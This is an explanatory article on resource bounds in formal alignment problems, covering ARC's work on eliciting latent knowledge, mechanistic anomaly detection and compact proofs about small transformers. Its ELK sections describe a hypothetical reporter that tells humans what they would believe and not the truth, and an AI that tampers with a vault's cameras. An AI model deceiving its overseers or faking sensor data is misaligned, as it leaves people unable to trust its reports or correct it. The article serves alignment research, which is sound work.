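# Computational efficiency requirements in formal alignment problems

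## Why a formal problem needs a limit on computation

AI alignment studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of the work is experimental, but some researchers try to turn a worry about AI systems into a precise problem, such as "find a procedure that reports what this model knows" (the problem of eliciting latent knowledge) or "explain why this network performs well". Many of these problems contain a resource bound, which is a limit on the time, memory, data or proof length that a solution may use. The bound is often what makes the problem hard, because a solver with no limit can try every possibility.

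### From an intuition to a problem

Posing a formal alignment problem means restating an intuition in the form "find an algorithm such that ..." and defining success precisely enough that others can check a proposed answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes for large gains from this formalization. Its list of open research problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, compares this formalization to the concept of entropy, which made information theory far more tractable.

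One example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Some colleagues of ARC's researchers shared this intuition and others did not, and the claim was too loose to argue about easily. The researchers therefore restated it for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that turn bits into bits. According to their first version, there is a fast algorithm V that reads a circuit together with a string of advice. For every circuit that outputs 1 on all inputs, some advice makes V accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

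Stating the claim formally exposed a flaw. V could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs, and accept if every output was 1. ARC dropped that version, partly for this reason, and wrote a stricter one. Its researchers also say that if the stricter conjecture proves false, they may lose faith in the idea behind it and change direction. The English sentence is probably too vague to be disproved in this way.

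Some concerns have not yet been stated as formal problems. For example, ARC also hopes to flag inputs on which a model does well for the wrong reasons, a plan called mechanistic anomaly detection. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher concedes that this hope sounds sensible in English but that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined conjecture.

### Running time and growth rates

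An algorithm's running time is the number of elementary steps it takes, usually expressed as a function of the size n of its input. A useful larger unit for neural networks is the forward pass, which is one run of the network on one input. A simple network with a million weights needs about two million floating-point operations (FLOPs) per forward pass, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. A method that runs this network 500 times therefore uses about a billion FLOPs.

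O( ) notation describes how an algorithm's use of a resource, such as time or memory, grows as n becomes large, ignoring constant factors. An algorithm that takes 3n² + 50n steps and one that takes 1,000n² steps are both O(n²), but at n = 10 the first takes 800 steps and the second takes 100,000. A constant factor that the notation leaves out is called a hidden constant.

Running time is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2^n, where adding 1 to n doubles the running time.

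| Number of steps | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000n | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| n² | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 2^n | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.1 × 10^301 | 2.0 × 10^3010 |

Two algorithms that take 1,000n and n² steps are equally fast at n = 1,000, their crossover point. Below it, the n² algorithm is faster, even though its step count grows more quickly with n.

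Theoretical computer scientists generally call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, defends this convention because it hardly depends on the details of the machine, and because an efficient algorithm that calls another efficient algorithm is still efficient. He acknowledges that an exponential algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps is much faster in practice than a polynomial one taking n^10000 steps, but replies that such cases have rarely come up. (The exponential algorithm remains faster until n reaches about 3 × 10^13.)

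A second objection matters more for alignment. O( ) describes a family of problems of growing size and, strictly speaking, has no bearing on any single size. In Aaronson's example, perfect play on an ordinary 8 × 8 chessboard might take 10^60 steps, but 10^60 is a constant, so the task is technically polynomial. A question about one trained model also concerns one fixed size. Aaronson again answers that growth rates usually have explanatory force until someone shows otherwise. That is a reasonable default, though it rests on experience with ordinary algorithms.

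### A network with 100-bit inputs

Suppose a network reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1, where 1 stands for behaviour its developer never wants to see. The problem is to determine whether any input produces a 1.

A simple algorithm answers this by running the network on every input and checking the output. There are 2^100 inputs, about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion forward passes a second, this would take about 4 × 10^13 years, roughly 2,900 times the age of the universe. A million machines running in parallel would still need 40 million years. An input of 100 bits is also short, equal to about six tokens (words or pieces of words) for a language model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens.

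The procedure is correct but useless, and the question as posed does not rule it out. Kurt Gödel described the same difficulty in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses. A computer can always determine whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking about 2^n strings, but for n = 1,000 the search could not finish within the lifetime of the universe. Gödel asked whether a machine could do it in only about Kn or Kn² steps, for some constant K. If we allow any fixed power of n, his question becomes the P versus NP problem: whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time.

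Faster methods exist for the 100-bit network, but they either solve an easier problem or need extra knowledge. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers a circuit of this size. Suppose it outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a rough analysis predicted 50%. About 10,000 random inputs are enough to detect the gap, and testing them takes ten microseconds at a billion per second. But if only one of the 2^100 inputs is bad, a second of random trials has about one chance in 10^21 of finding it.

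Suppose that only the first 10 bits of a circuit's 100-bit input affect its output. Anyone who knows this can determine the output for every input with 1,024 forward passes instead of 2^100. Much of the research on explaining networks is a search for facts about structure that reduce computation in this way.

A shortcut that worked for all circuits would be better still. But deciding whether some input makes a circuit output 1 is a version of the satisfiability problem, which is among the hardest problems in NP, so a polynomial-time method for every circuit would prove that P equals NP. Whether P equals NP is still an open question. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in early October 2026 included major results in theoretical computer science, but according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), it brought nobody closer to settling this one.

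Later that month AI systems did overturn a related belief. The exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas built from three-variable clauses, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents Anthropic's algorithm, where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)), times a polynomial.

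This is a better growth rate than 2^n, but it doesn't help with 100 variables. If the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are base 2, the exponent at n = 100 is 106, slightly worse than the 100 for exhaustive search. The exponent drops below n only when n passes 65,536, and reaches half of n only at n = 2^256.

*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) works through the parameters in OpenAI's paper and finds that the version of the algorithm with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold a larger input. Someone may yet find an algorithm with a lower threshold, but for now the theorem, though very important to complexity theory, does not reduce the computation needed to check a real formula.

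### What happens when the limit is missing

Removing the limit on computation can change an alignment problem in three ways. The problem may become trivial, because brute-force search or a full simulation of the process counts as a solution. It may become meaningless, because every candidate satisfies the definition, as when a translator with unlimited computation can match any network to any description of it. Or it may stay meaningful but have a different answer, as when a defender with unlimited computation can detect a flaw that a defender with realistic limits cannot.

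If a problem is trivial without a limit on computation, the fix is to limit the solver. ARC's conjecture does this by requiring V to run in polynomial time. Without that condition, V could run the circuit on every input and would not need advice. If instead the answer to a problem depends on computing power, the person posing it has to decide whose computing power is relevant.

Limiting the solver's computation may not help when the definition itself has become empty, because the unlimited computation is inside the definition. Complexity theorists ran into this when they tried to define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Under one natural definition, which Aaronson describes, every problem in P qualifies. That definition calls a problem hardest if a polynomial-time algorithm with access to a solver for it could solve everything else in P, but such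 an algorithm can ignore the solver and do the work itself. Theorists fixed the definition by weakening the algorithm that uses the solver. One common choice limits it to about log n bits of working memory for an input of size n, which most of them believe is too little to solve every problem in P without the solver.

### Why the model sets the scale

A polynomial-time requirement excludes the search through 2^100 inputs, but it still allows methods that no developer would use. For example, a safety check runs in polynomial time if the number of operations it needs is the square of the number of weights. For a network with a trillion weights, that is 10^24 operations, while one forward pass takes about 2 × 10^12 if every weight is used. Vetting a single answer would therefore take as much computation as about 500 billion forward passes.

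Researchers who want usable methods therefore measure a method's computation against the model's own. ARC wants to estimate a network's average output in time O(Time(M)/ε²), where Time(M) is the time one forward pass takes and ε sets the permitted error. With ε = 0.01, this is the time of about 10,000 forward passes, up to a constant factor. The network's size affects the limit only through Time(M), so the target remains meaningful as models grow. This limit doesn't cover finding the explanation that the estimate relies on, which ARC compares with the computation used to train the network. If the two take equal computation, the "alignment tax", meaning the extra computation a safe system needs over an unsafe one, is 100%. ARC considers that a small tax for avoiding a catastrophe.

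The reasons for limiting computation are more commercial and political than mathematical. A developer whose safety method multiplies its costs by a thousand will fall behind one who skips it, and will be tempted to skip it too. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, explains that safety methods "break down" when they can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. On this view, a method that is safe but too expensive to compete has also failed. ARC's own programme depends on a bet that explaining what a network does is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training was. Christiano puts the odds of that at less than even.

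The rule has exceptions. A slow check may be acceptable if a developer runs it once per model instead of once per answer. Slow algorithms can also be useful as theory. AISI invites practical methods for estimating how often a model fails in some very rare way, but it would also welcome a "galactic" algorithm, one whose advantage appears only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

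## Eliciting latent knowledge: what unlimited computation would and would not solve

A brute-force search can find the bad inputs of a 100-bit network by checking which ones make it output 1. Nobody has such a test in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because the AI system has to report even facts that the people asking cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem for ARC in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and included a limit on computation. Without that limit, some parts of the problem become easy, but the central part may not.

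### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The actuators are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences, people or a model imitating them judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a sequence whose footage looks good.

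Some sequences lead to good footage only because someone has tampered with what the camera sees. A thief might swap the diamond for a copy, or someone might put a picture of it in front of the camera. If the predictor forecasts the footage correctly in such a case, its computation must somewhere reflect the tampering, and in this sense the predictor "knows" about it. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, so they restrict themselves to cases that nobody would seriously dispute.

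To extract this knowledge, the developer adds a second output to the network, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The developer can get reliable training data only from situations that people understand, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. The developer hopes that the reporter will also answer honestly in situations people don't understand.

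At least two reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's computation that correspond to "diamond" and "room" and answers from those.
- The human simulator takes the predicted footage, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as the answer.

On easy questions people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and the data doesn't favour either one. If the people who label the data make a few mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. But when a thief covers the camera with a perfect picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

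To make the problem concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayesian networks, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Inference in such a network means working out the probable values of unobserved variables. The direct translator is then a set of functions from the predictor's variables to the human's. The human simulator performs inference in the human's network, using only the footage and the actions. The researchers want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe one plausible predictor for which it would produce the human simulator. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that such a method is possible.

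### The limit in the problem statement

A solution has to compete with an "unaligned benchmark", meaning the architecture, loss function and training algorithm that a developer with no concern for honesty would use. The honest version must do the original task about as well, with similar training computation and running time. Ideally, the computation it adds would grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark itself needs.

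One of the main objections in the ELK report depends entirely on this limit. AI assistants might teach people enough science to correctly label situations that would once have fooled them. Christiano and colleagues object that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than science does. A system that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, that only predicts the fold. Within the benchmark's compute limit, the predictor could then use facts that no human-understandable model contains.

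With unlimited computation, the assistants could continue until people had caught up. If this were the only obstacle, ELK would then be trivial.

### What brute force and full simulation supply

A developer with unlimited computation and unlimited time to think could record every intermediate value in the predictor for every possible sequence of actions, change any variable and run the predictor again, and have experts argue for a thousand years about what a single variable means. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who simulate our universe giving us the simulation's code, enough computing power to run it, and a renderer that turns it into video. Working out the underlying rules from inside the simulation might take humanity tens of thousands of years, but with the running code, finding the parts that correspond to familiar objects might take only a few years.

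In principle, the developer can also search all possible reporters and list those that answer every training question correctly, because a network of fixed size whose weights have fixed precision has only finitely many possible settings. If the network is large enough, the list includes the direct translator, but it also includes the human simulator and a vast number of others that agree on the training questions and differ elsewhere. To choose among them, the developer needs a test that the direct translator passes and the human simulator fails, and more searching does not produce such a test.

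Extra computation also does not make the human simulator honest. Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter that performs perfect inference in the human's network. Suppose the vault's camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities a person could think of. A human observer might check three and miss the one a human operator used, but this reporter would in effect check all hundred. Now suppose the vault's AI corrupts the camera through a transistor effect that depends on unknown physics. The human's network has no variable for this effect, so even perfect inference leads to the belief that the diamond is safe.

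Full simulation leaves a similar gap. An appendix to the ELK report uses as an example John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor models individual cells, but the inhabitants see only the total number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects, such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally. A full simulation gives the state of every cell at every step, but it can't be used to answer "Will there be a D at location (4, 10) at step 30?" until someone has established which pattern of cells counts as a D.

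In this case a patient person would probably find the match, since few common patterns have five cells and travel diagonally. That is some evidence that unlimited deliberation would be enough. But the predictor's variables might not correspond as closely to human concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology that never refer to individual people. To see what is happening behind the real camera, someone might want to place a virtual one inside such a model, but they would have to solve the translation problem before they could draw the picture.

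With unlimited computation, an algorithm could simulate a million years of expert debate and output the verdict. The verdict is reliable only if the experts can tell a correct translation from one that merely convinces them. Christiano and colleagues think the correct one might be obvious once people saw it, but they want to describe how people would recognise it for any predictor. They do not expect anyone to have time to carry out that procedure, but they want to be convinced that a team with enough time could. This part of their standard therefore sets no limit on resources, and in 2021 they could not meet it.

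The claim that ELK is trivial with unlimited computation is unproven and probably rests on confusing two difficulties. Unlimited computation removes the difficulty of learning as much as the predictor has learned, but it does not obviously supply a definition of the right translation, which a brute-force search needs as its stopping criterion.

### Penalising slow reporters

Penalizing computation is also a possible tool for solving ELK. If two reporters give the same answers in training, the developer can penalize a property that only the bad one has, and a long running time is a natural candidate. The human simulator must perform inference in the human's whole network to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator may only have to look up something the predictor has already computed.

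But the direct translator can need more computation as the predictor grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 10^9 steps to run inference in the human's network, whatever the predictor's size, and that the direct translator has to combine a thousandth of the predictor's variables at one step each. If the predictor has 10^10 variables, the direct translator needs 10^7 steps and is 100 times faster than the human simulator. If it has 10^13, the direct translator needs 10^10 steps and is ten times slower.

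That last assumption is open to question, because exact inference about the real world is often intractable. If the footage shows an encrypted message, for example, decrypting it could take any computer too long. The predictor has already done a lot of inference that the direct translator can reuse, and this advantage might grow as predictors get larger. But the human simulator may never need to solve such problems in training, since the direct translator might not be able to decrypt the message either. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample much less discouraging than their earlier ones. They leave open whether some clever set of training questions could make the direct translator faster than the human simulator.

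Their Game of Life appendix gives a more explicit version of the counterexample. To look for an object, the direct translator has to compare every cell in the object's pattern, so its time is proportional to the pattern's size. The researchers assume that the inhabitants' observations become coarser as their objects get larger, so the human simulator's time grows more slowly. Beyond some size, the human simulator is therefore the faster reporter. The argument is asymptotic and doesn't specify that size. It rules out the time penalty as a worst-case solution, but doesn't show whether the penalty would fail on a particular network.

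A related idea is to penalize the reporter for the computation behind every variable it reads. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, so it would receive the largest penalty. This penalty can help only if the developer also limits the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter would read only the raw inputs, incur almost no penalty, and recompute everything else, including the footage.

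Even with both limits in place, Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample. A thief rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and plans to steal it only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the predictor has computed this much, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether a theft will happen is still uncertain. A reporter that saves time by stopping at whichever conclusion comes first will answer "safe".

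The developer could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. If two nearly identical sequences of actions both involve tampering, but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions it only in that one looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter can always find some consistent set of stories, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. If so, a dishonest reporter with unlimited computation would pass every check. The hope is that, for a reporter with limited computation, keeping the stories consistent takes more computation than telling the truth.

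They also describe how a dishonest reporter might reduce that computation. To fake the right correlations, it needs information about where the human's beliefs are wrong. It could get this by running the full predictor many times, but a much smaller model might also be enough. If the human's network has size N and the predictor has size 10^12 × N, a model of size 2N could expose many of the human's errors, and the reporter could run it many times with less computation than one direct translation would take. The researchers consider this argument far from conclusive.

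### Three meanings of "know"

How much computation ELK requires also depends on how much knowledge the reporter has to convey. Alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out in 2022 that if the correct translation can require arbitrarily large amounts of computation, no reporter that is practical to run can compute it. A solution therefore needs some argument that the correct translation requires little enough computation to be practical. He distinguished three levels of knowledge, which make the problem progressively easier.

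Level 3, the hardest, is probabilistic knowledge, where the predictor "knows" anything that someone could infer from its internal activity. If it represents how a row of dominoes stands, the reporter has to predict how they will fall, which may take an arbitrarily detailed simulation. Reporting more than the predictor knew does no harm to safety, but such a reporter could require more computation than is feasible.

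At level 2, computationally accessible knowledge, the predictor knows a fact only if a slightly modified version of the predictor could report it with little extra computation. Demski's example is a book that describes an extremely fast sorting algorithm. A programmer who owns the book knows, for practical purposes, how to write the algorithm, but one who owns only an encrypted copy does not, even if the copy determines the text completely. A reader with unlimited computation could try every key and would find the two books equally useful, so the difference between levels 2 and 3 depends on a limit on computation.

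Demski proposed a formula for level 2. Take a program that reads a record of the predictor's computation and outputs two bits. The first bit indicates whether the program can determine some fact X in this situation, and the second gives the answer. If the program is K bits long and runs for T steps, the predictor has "L-knowledge" of X when the first bit is 1 and

K + log T < L.

With logarithms to base 2, a 40-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps scores 60. The first output bit allows the program to abstain where the predictor's activity doesn't determine the answer. Without it, the program would have to be right in every situation. Requiring a correct answer in only one situation would be too weak, since either "always output yes" or "always output no" would pass.

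The logarithm makes this a weak limit on time. A search through 2^128 encryption keys adds only 128 to the score, the same as making the program 128 bits longer. A translator for a large network would probably take millions of bits to write down. Any L high enough to allow it would also allow a short program that breaks the encryption by trying every key, so the encrypted book would count as known after all. A separate limit on T, proportional to the predictor's running time, would exclude that program.

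Level 1 is knowledge of one's own knowledge. Demski imagines someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons but whose predictions all agree with chemistry. This person knows some chemistry in the level 2 sense but is not aware of knowing it. Demski argues that deception requires such awareness, because a deceiver has to know that it could have told the truth. If so, preventing deception might require a solution only at level 1. The level 2 formula also allows translations that run quickly but take an enormous search to find. Level 1 might also limit that search, but Demski had no formal definition of it.

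Christiano replied that the translator may be arbitrarily complex in absolute terms without being arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. If "knowledge" covers only what the predictor uses to reduce its error, a reporter might need little more complexity than the predictor plus a term for the human's way of thinking. Training the two together might then take only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone. He hoped this was true but did not prove it.

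### Primes and their impostors

ARC later looked for a way around the translation problem. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* treats the diamond's actual presence in the vault as the normal reason for it to appear on camera. The task is then to determine, for each new prediction, whether the diamond appears for that reason or a different one. This requires only a way to distinguish two causes of the same output, not a full translation between the predictor's concepts and human ones.

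Christiano works through a well-understood example of two such causes from number theory in Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022). The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random number a below n, computes a^n, and passes n if the remainder after division by n is a. Every prime passes. The test is fast because repeated squaring computes a^n in a number of multiplications proportional to the number of digits in n. Most composite numbers fail for most choices of a, so a few repetitions detect them.

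A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 after division by p. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, the exponents p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. So if a shares no factor with 561, a^560 leaves remainder 1 after division by each of the three primes, and therefore also by 561. The remaining values of a pass for a similar reason. In general, a composite number n is a Carmichael number if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p.

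Primes and Carmichael numbers thus produce the same output through different mechanisms. Trial division, the brute-force method, always tells them apart. It quickly finds that 561 is divisible by 3, but it may need about 2^1024 divisions, roughly 10^308, to confirm that a 2048-bit number is prime. A Carmichael number has at least three prime factors, so for a 2048-bit one, trial division would find a factor within about 2^683 divisions, which is also infeasible.

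The Miller–Rabin test can detect composites such as 561 with little computation by checking the intermediate steps of almost the same calculation. If n is an odd prime, a number's square leaves remainder 1 when divided by n only if the number itself leaves remainder 1 or n − 1. For n = 561, 2^560 leaves remainder 1. Halving the exponent gives 2^280, which also leaves 1, and halving it again gives 2^140, which leaves 67. So 67² leaves remainder 1 (67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1), but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 cannot be prime.

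One round of this test takes a few thousand multiplications for a 2048-bit number. A composite number passes a round with probability at most 1/4, so its chance of passing 40 rounds with independently chosen values of a is below one in 10^24.

With unlimited computation, we can tell these two causes apart by trial division, so the question is interesting only if we require an efficient method. The example also leaves out the other half of ELK. Trial division works because mathematicians have a definition of "prime" that a computer can check, but nobody has a definition of "the diamond is in the room" in terms of an arbitrary predictor's variables.

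The danger comes from searching for outputs that pass. Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who tests random numbers will rarely mistake a composite for a prime. But suppose an AI searches for a number that passes the Fermat test for every a and also has a second property, which is rare among primes and common among composites. An extreme example is being a multiple of 17 larger than 17. No prime has this property, so every number the search returns is a Carmichael number, starting with 561. Similarly, if protecting the diamond becomes harder than faking the footage, a search for actions with good footage will mostly return fakes.

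### Whether a cheap test exists, and whether training can find it

ARC's preferred plan in 2022 was to show that an efficient method can always tell sufficiently distinct mechanisms apart. Christiano knew of no counterexample, and good tests exist even for primality, which came closest to being one.

Another of his examples involves the determinant of a large matrix with many zeros. The determinant is a sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and column. It is zero if every product contains a zero, but it can also be zero because non-zero products happen to cancel. One can tell these cases apart by replacing the non-zero entries with random numbers and computing the determinant again. It will still be zero in the first case, but almost certainly not in the second.

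Despite these examples, Christiano gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He had two reasons:

- The claim covers all circuits, so it would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks alike. A failure to find counterexamples to something so sweeping is weak evidence, especially when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for outsiders to look for one.
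- A cheap test may exist without anyone having an automatic way to find it. Training might discover something like the Fermat test and never discover anything like Miller–Rabin.

The history of Carmichael numbers gives some support to the second reason. Alwin Korselt published the divisibility criterion for these false positives in 1899, but mathematicians had no fast and reliable way to tell large ones from primes until the 1970s.

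The stronger tests resemble the Fermat test, but nobody knows a mechanical procedure for turning the Fermat test into a stronger one. They are also somewhat more complicated, so they may be harder to learn. Christiano would be reassured by a recipe, such as "randomise these parts of the Fermat test", that took fewer parameters to specify than the Fermat test itself, because a training process that could find the Fermat test could then plausibly also find the recipe.

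In *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Joe Benton, commenting on the post, drew the same distinction more formally by separating two claims. The weaker claim is that for each model, some efficient algorithm takes an input and outputs which mechanism the model used on it. The stronger claim is that a single efficient algorithm takes any model and outputs such an algorithm for it. Primality satisfies the weaker claim, since Miller–Rabin exists, but nobody knows a general method that would have produced Miller–Rabin from the Fermat test.

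The stronger claim is probably false as it stands. Someone could build a circuit that outputs 1 if either of two conditions holds, then obfuscate it so that no efficient algorithm can recover the conditions from the circuit alone. In the reply to Benton, Christiano accepts this and points out that whoever found the obfuscated circuit could have found the key just as easily. He needs a discriminator that may use advice, provided the advice is no harder to learn than the model was. This replaces an absolute efficiency requirement with one relative to the computation needed to train the model.

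If even the weaker claim fails for sensor tampering, most known approaches fail too. A loss function that rewards honest answers does not help if no efficient reporter can compute those answers, and interpretability research cannot uncover a distinction that no efficient algorithm can draw. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), also by Christiano, even perfect labels for arbitrarily complex situations would not be enough to train a reporter. In a sense, the AI would not "know" that it was tampering with the camera, even though its plan depended on doing so.

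Christiano finds this situation very strange but is unwilling to dismiss it, and suggests several ways out. Developers could add so many independent sensors that faking all of them is harder than protecting the diamond. They could make tampering too difficult to happen by accident, and then try to detect any tampering in the part of the system that proposes actions. Or they could look for a property that separates sensor tampering from cases like primality, such as a detailed mechanical model of the vault. He worries that the first approach leads to a world in which only the strength of physical defences stops the most capable systems from tampering.

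### Finding a behaviour and explaining it

Telling two mechanisms apart is a different problem from finding an explanation specific enough to separate them. Christiano's post on explaining behaviours argues that finding such an explanation might also be computationally feasible. Once researchers have a formal definition of an explanation and a program that checks one, finding explanations becomes a well-posed search problem, and the computation it requires can be compared with the computation needed to find the model.

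The simplest hope is that explanations are no larger than the models they explain. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters. If an argument with at most that many parameters explains why GPT-3 tends to use "happy" and "smile" together, an exhaustive search for the argument would take no longer than an exhaustive search for the model. Real training improves a model in small steps rather than searching exhaustively, so no step can require a larger change to the explanation than to the model.

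The Game of Life is a counterexample to this simple version. Its rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but the explanation for some regularity in its behaviour might involve one particular pattern of 250 cells. An exhaustive search through 250-bit patterns takes 2^50 (about a quadrillion) times as long as one through 200-bit rules.

The idea may still hold under a different comparison. A pattern can produce a noticeable regularity only if it turns up fairly often when the simulation runs. Someone who uses as much computation searching random cells as the model uses simulating them should therefore find it too. The conjecture then becomes that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center had neither a strong argument for this in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

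In *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026, Christiano described ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He considers this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually made sense of essentially every surprising result they have studied. Neural networks look like an exception, because nobody can derive from GPT-5.6's weights how often it solves randomly generated maths problems, even though anyone can measure the rate. Christiano thinks that such a model is only quantitatively more complex than the systems people already understand.

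The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Christiano considers this bet much riskier than the first. His evidence is again the history of mathematics, in which people found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. If gradient descent now finds the phenomena, perhaps it can find the explanations as well.

The historical record may be a biased sample, though. People working by hand tend to notice patterns simple enough to understand, and gradient descent has no such bias. The record also provides little evidence about the relative amounts of computation needed to find and explain patterns at the scale of a modern network, where a small difference in growth rates would matter enormously. Christiano himself describes the bet as a hypothesis about how these amounts grow.

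He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, and using them to answer questions that cannot be answered by sampling. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

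## Proofs about small networks: running every input as the explanation to beat

Under one formal definition, an explanation of a network is good if it shortens a proof that the network performs well. This definition comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a project ARC funded. The researchers tested it on networks small enough for brute-force search, so they could compare each proof with the exact answer.

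### The brute-force proof

The networks read K whole numbers and output the largest, a task called Max-of-K. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. Each network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with only one layer and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of all possible sequences correctly.

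The theorem to prove about each network is that its accuracy over all sequences is at least some number b. A proof consists of a program that computes b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that b is never more than the true accuracy. The same short argument holds whatever the weights, so the length of a proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

Two such programs can be written without understanding the network. One always outputs 0, which is a valid but useless ("vacuous") lower bound on any accuracy. The other runs the network on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 sequences and outputs the fraction it gets right. In that case b is the exact accuracy, so no proof can give a better bound. But the program would be the same if the network had memorised every answer, and someone who follows each step learns nothing about how the network finds the largest number. Yip, Agrawal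 and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, write that this kind of exhaustive evaluation provides "zero understanding".

The bound alone can't measure understanding, because the proof that uses no understanding gets the best bound. Understanding can make the program faster. Someone who knows that the network ignores the order of the numbers, for example, doesn't have to check every order. Gross and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by both the bound and the length of the proof it allows.

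In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) use a program that takes the network's weights and a string π that encodes the explanation. The program must output a valid bound on accuracy even if π is false, though the bound may then be weak. Without this requirement, π could simply state a high accuracy and the program could return it unchecked.

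The brute-force program takes O(v^(k+1)·k·d) steps, where v is the number of possible tokens (here the 64 numbers), k is the length of the sequence, and d is the length of the vectors inside the network (here 32). For K = 4 this is about 2^47 FLOPs. For K = 20 it would be about 2^148, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

### Checking triples instead of sequences

The networks find the largest number with an attention head. The head gives each number a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average information about the numbers. Gross and colleagues found that the score rises by about 1.24 when the number rises by 1. Because the weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number 1 smaller would. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, the 40 gets about 100 million times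 the weight of the 25. The head then copies the number with the most weight to the output, almost regardless of the numbers' positions.

The first shorter proof works as follows:

1. Call a sequence pure if it contains at most three different numbers: its maximum, its last number and one other. The last number has a special role because the network gives its answer at that position.
2. Prove that if the network is right on certain pure sequences, it is also right on the mixed sequences related to them. To cover 12, 40, 7, 25, for example, the program checks pure sequences such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25.
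3. For each combination of maximum, last number, third number and number of copies of the third, check the least favourable order.

The second step works because the head computes an average, so a mixture of 12s and 7s can't push the network's output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. The actual theorem is more complicated, because replacing a number also changes the weights. A cruder theorem that allowed any weights would certify 0%, since it would have to cover the case where the maximum gets no weight.

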